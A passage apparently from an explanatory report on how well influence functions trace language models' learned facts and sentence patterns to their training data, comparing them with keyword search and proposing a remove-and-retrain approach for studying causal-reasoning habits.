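The remaining sentences were often relevant in a looser way. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence about a boy hurting his knee might help. The low figures are therefore weaker evidence against influence functions, but a high score also does not show what in a sentence mattered. For the "himself" pattern, an ordinary keyword search did better than influence functions and found only sentences from the removed set.

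Facts were hard to trace partly because the models learned them from scattered evidence. Removing the sentences that supported a fact lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points on average. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France.

The researchers trained each small model only once, on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text. Results may be better at larger scale, where earlier work suggests that influence functions pick up more abstract similarities. But Sindlinger and colleagues report that the study of procedural knowledge, which used models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

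A habit of causal inference would probably be harder to trace than a fact, because it should depend on many documents, and influence functions can miss their combined effects. Passages that treat a correlation as a cause have few words in common, so a keyword search would not find them. A classifier like the one Isch and colleagues used on research abstracts might find enough of them to remove. Researchers could then retrain the model without them and measure the change in its causal reasoning without estimating any document's influence.
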